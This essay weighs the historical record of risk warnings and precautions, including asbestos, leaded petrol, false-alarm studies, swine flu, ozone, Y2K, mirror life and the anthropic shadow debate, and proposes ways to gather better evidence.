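Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, but 1965 is a fair date to choose because most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer.

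Governments took about fifty years to act on warnings about leaded petrol. Many experts warned of the danger to health in 1925, when American officials held a one-day hearing on the new fuel. An equally effective alcohol additive was available at the time, but countries began to phase out lead only in the 1970s. For several decades hardly anyone outside the industry studied the effects, so governments learned very little by waiting. After the phase-out, the lead in children's blood fell quickly.

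### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors also wanted cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. They asked industry representatives for examples and heard about an American publication with some 25 of them. The editors asked for the strongest half dozen but received none.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from critics of regulation and from interviews. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

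| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms were an American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

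Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they count many uncertain risks as real. He argues that in some cases they treat a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause. A Scientific Alliance opinion article published by the Cambridge Network criticises the definition for ignoring every alarm that did not lead to regulation. The MMR scare shows why this matters. No government restricted the vaccine, but frightened parents in Britain refused it, and vaccination rates fell.

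The share of false alarms, four in 88, also depends on which cases are counted and how the unsettled ones turn out. Without the unsettled cases and those that failed on other grounds, four of the remaining 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half the unsettled cases proved harmless and met the other condition for a false alarm, the share would rise to 20 in 64, almost a third. None of these figures measures how often precaution is mistaken, because critics chose the 88 cases and nobody counted all the precautions that regulators had taken. The review's claim that false alarms are much rarer than missed ones is unsupported for the same reason, since the editors also selected the missed alarms, choosing well-known ones.

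### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it almost certainly could not, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction released it. A few physicists spent some time checking this before the test went ahead in July 1945.

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) quotes a report in which physicists called further work on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere "highly desirable". Baum treats this as a doubt they had before the first nuclear test. But the report is dated August 1946, about a year after the test, so it is poor evidence of what they thought beforehand. Countries have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear bombs, one of them about 2,500 times as powerful as the first, without igniting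 the atmosphere.

The calculation was right, but American weapons designers got a later one wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Skilled physicists can be confident and wrong about a new weapon, which is a reason to have outsiders check such calculations, though secrecy ruled that out in 1945.

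### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria related to those in the human gut, but colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists to put off the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume the work, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous experiments. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within a few years, as evidence grew that the work was safe.

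No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, and by 1982 patients were using insulin made by altered bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, later regretted it and thought the fears exaggerated. Others still regard the Asilomar meeting as a model of scientific responsibility. Both views can be right, since the precaution may have been reasonable given what was known at the time. It also disrupted research fairly little, because most experiments stopped for only about seven months and the later rules were easy to loosen. But the meeting did not cover biological weapons, and few of its methods would work for a technology that many rival companies are racing to sell.

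### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the 1918 strain, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and experts believed that every new strain before it had caused a major epidemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought that distribution would then take too long. This was a serious objection, because in the 1957 pandemic clinics had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the large outbreaks began. But Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never properly discussed the suggestion in its meeting. Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave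 it to six volunteers, and only four had symptoms, all of them minor.

No second outbreak had appeared by the time vaccination began in October. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected roughly 200 to 400 of those vaccinated, or one in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The programme cost about $124 million, and lawsuits probably added $100 million.

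Hansen and Tickner call the programme a false alarm but doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew at the time. The cost-loss rule supports their view. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $224 million was worthwhile whenever the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 11 percent. For a repeat of 1918, the threshold would have been far lower. But the rule compares vaccinating only with doing nothing, and officials had a third option. They could have sent the stored vaccine to clinics and started injections only if there was a second outbreak. That would have risked some delay, but because the virus had disappeared, nobody would have been vaccinated and suffered side effects.

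### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays within a few years. Joseph Farman's team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it to a full phase-out. The weak initial limits did not prevent stronger ones, partly because the treaty provided for regular reviews and manufacturers had found substitutes.

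Even so, the European Environment Agency expected the delay to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that projected the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that emissions from chemical production and debris from space could set recovery back by up to a decade.

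In 2026 the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and says that recovery is still on track. One of the scientists estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Scientists can estimate this because they can measure the chemicals and know how they destroy ozone. Without such an estimate, people could judge the Montreal Protocol only by the size of the hole, and might mistake the effect of unusual weather for a failure of the treaty.

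### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most of the repairs came in the late 1990s. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at around $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume mentions the problem as a possible false alarm.

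Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less for the year 2000 computer bug and also had few serious failures. This comparison is some of the best evidence available, but those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for all their customers. The faults were real. An English hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The most important repairs were probably necessary, but many others could probably have waited until something broke.

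The better a precaution works, the more unnecessary it looks, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose governments act on 100 warnings, 50 of them correct, and their precautions prevent 45 of the 50 disasters. Anyone who judges the warnings by whether a disaster followed will count 95 false alarms, nearly twice the actual 50.

### British plans for ash and pandemics

Governments sometimes study a warning but do little else. *The catastrophic primacy of reactivity over proactivity in governmental risk assessment* (JuanGarcia, 2021) gives a British example. A government panel considered the danger from volcanic ash in 2005, apparently without much effect. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, authorities closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. While passengers were stranded, regulators had to agree on how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through.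 Britain added volcanoes to its national risk register in 2012.

In 2016 Exercise Cygnus simulated a pandemic and showed that Britain was not ready for one. The government says it acted on the lessons, but the exercise was about influenza, which the risk register treated as a far greater threat than other new diseases. The register listed up to 100 possible deaths from an outbreak of a new infectious disease. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

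Two cases cannot establish JuanGarcia's view that governments take a risk seriously only after it has happened, especially since both cases became famous because the preparations failed. In the pandemic case, Britain had a warning, a plan and a rehearsal, but all three relied on a wrong assumption about which virus would come. Measures that work against many diseases, such as preparing to expand testing quickly, would have depended less on predicting the virus correctly.

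### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form and its DNA from the right-handed one. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

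In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

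Scientists discussed the proposal at several international meetings in 2025, including in Paris and Manchester. They broadly supported not making mirror bacteria but agreed less on which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror-image proteins cannot reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build such proteins cheaply, is harder to classify because it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued that mirror life is still very distant and that broad limits would hold back valuable work.

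Researchers and companies would give up unusually little by not making mirror bacteria. No company sells a product that depends on them, and few laboratories could make progress towards building one, whereas the 2023 letter on AI asked companies to stop work they were already competing over. Biologists can test parts of the argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous by using mirror molecules and ordinary immune cells, without making anything that can reproduce, although Collingridge thought people could rarely know enough to control a technology this early. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, people will probably never know for certain how dangerous it would have been.

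### Cases missing from the record

Historians choose cases after they know the outcome, and the hindsight experiments suggest that knowing it makes the early signs look clearer than they were. Lucy Deane is remembered because she was right about asbestos. Other inspectors may have given equally plausible warnings about dusts that proved harmless, but hardly anyone would write about those inspectors. Collections of ignored warnings therefore tend to make warnings look more reliable than they are. The preparedness paradox has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

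Human extinction is missing from the historical record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of it. If half of 100 Earth-like planets suffered a catastrophe that destroys intelligent life nine times out of ten, observers would survive on 55 planets, and only five of those would have the catastrophe in their past. It would appear in about 9 percent of the surviving planets' histories, although it struck 50 percent of all the planets.

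The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias a careful estimate, because survival is also evidence about the danger. For example, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. Similarly, people are more likely to exist on planets where the danger is low. Defenders of the anthropic shadow answer that everyone who can ask about the danger has survived it, so their survival is not evidence of how great it was.

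Suppose that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and that the risk of one is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year. The probability of eighty years without a war would be 92 percent at the lower rate and 45 percent at the higher one. If survival counts as evidence, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, and the average estimate of the risk falls from 0.55 percent a year to 0.39 percent. If it does not count, neither figure changes. Thomas has the better argument, but the estimated risk is serious on either view. The dispute hardly matters for a technology that nobody has built, such as mirror bacteria, because humanity's long survival is no evidence of how dangerous it would be.

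### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could build a more useful record by registering every serious warning when someone makes it, before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry would include the probability, the expected date and the observation that would prove the warning wrong. Researchers could then count how many warnings came true, separating those that governments acted on from those they ignored. People with no part in the original dispute should judge the results, including the harm that an alarm does even when no regulation follows.

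Comparisons would help separate prevented disasters from false alarms. Before 2000, engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and see whether it failed. If the harm would stay local and governments introduce a safeguard in some places earlier than others, researchers can compare the results. Some natural dangers leave evidence outside the anthropic shadow, such as the Moon's craters, which record asteroid impacts that could not have killed anyone on Earth.

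None of this would produce a reliable failure rate for extinction warnings. If 3,000 comparable warnings each carried a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, there would still be a 5 percent chance that no disaster followed any of them, and nobody will ever have that many warnings of human extinction. Researchers can test whether the same experts and methods give accurate probabilities for smaller dangers, such as laboratory accidents or regional epidemics. Experts who did badly on those would deserve less trust about extinction, but doing well would not prove them right about it.
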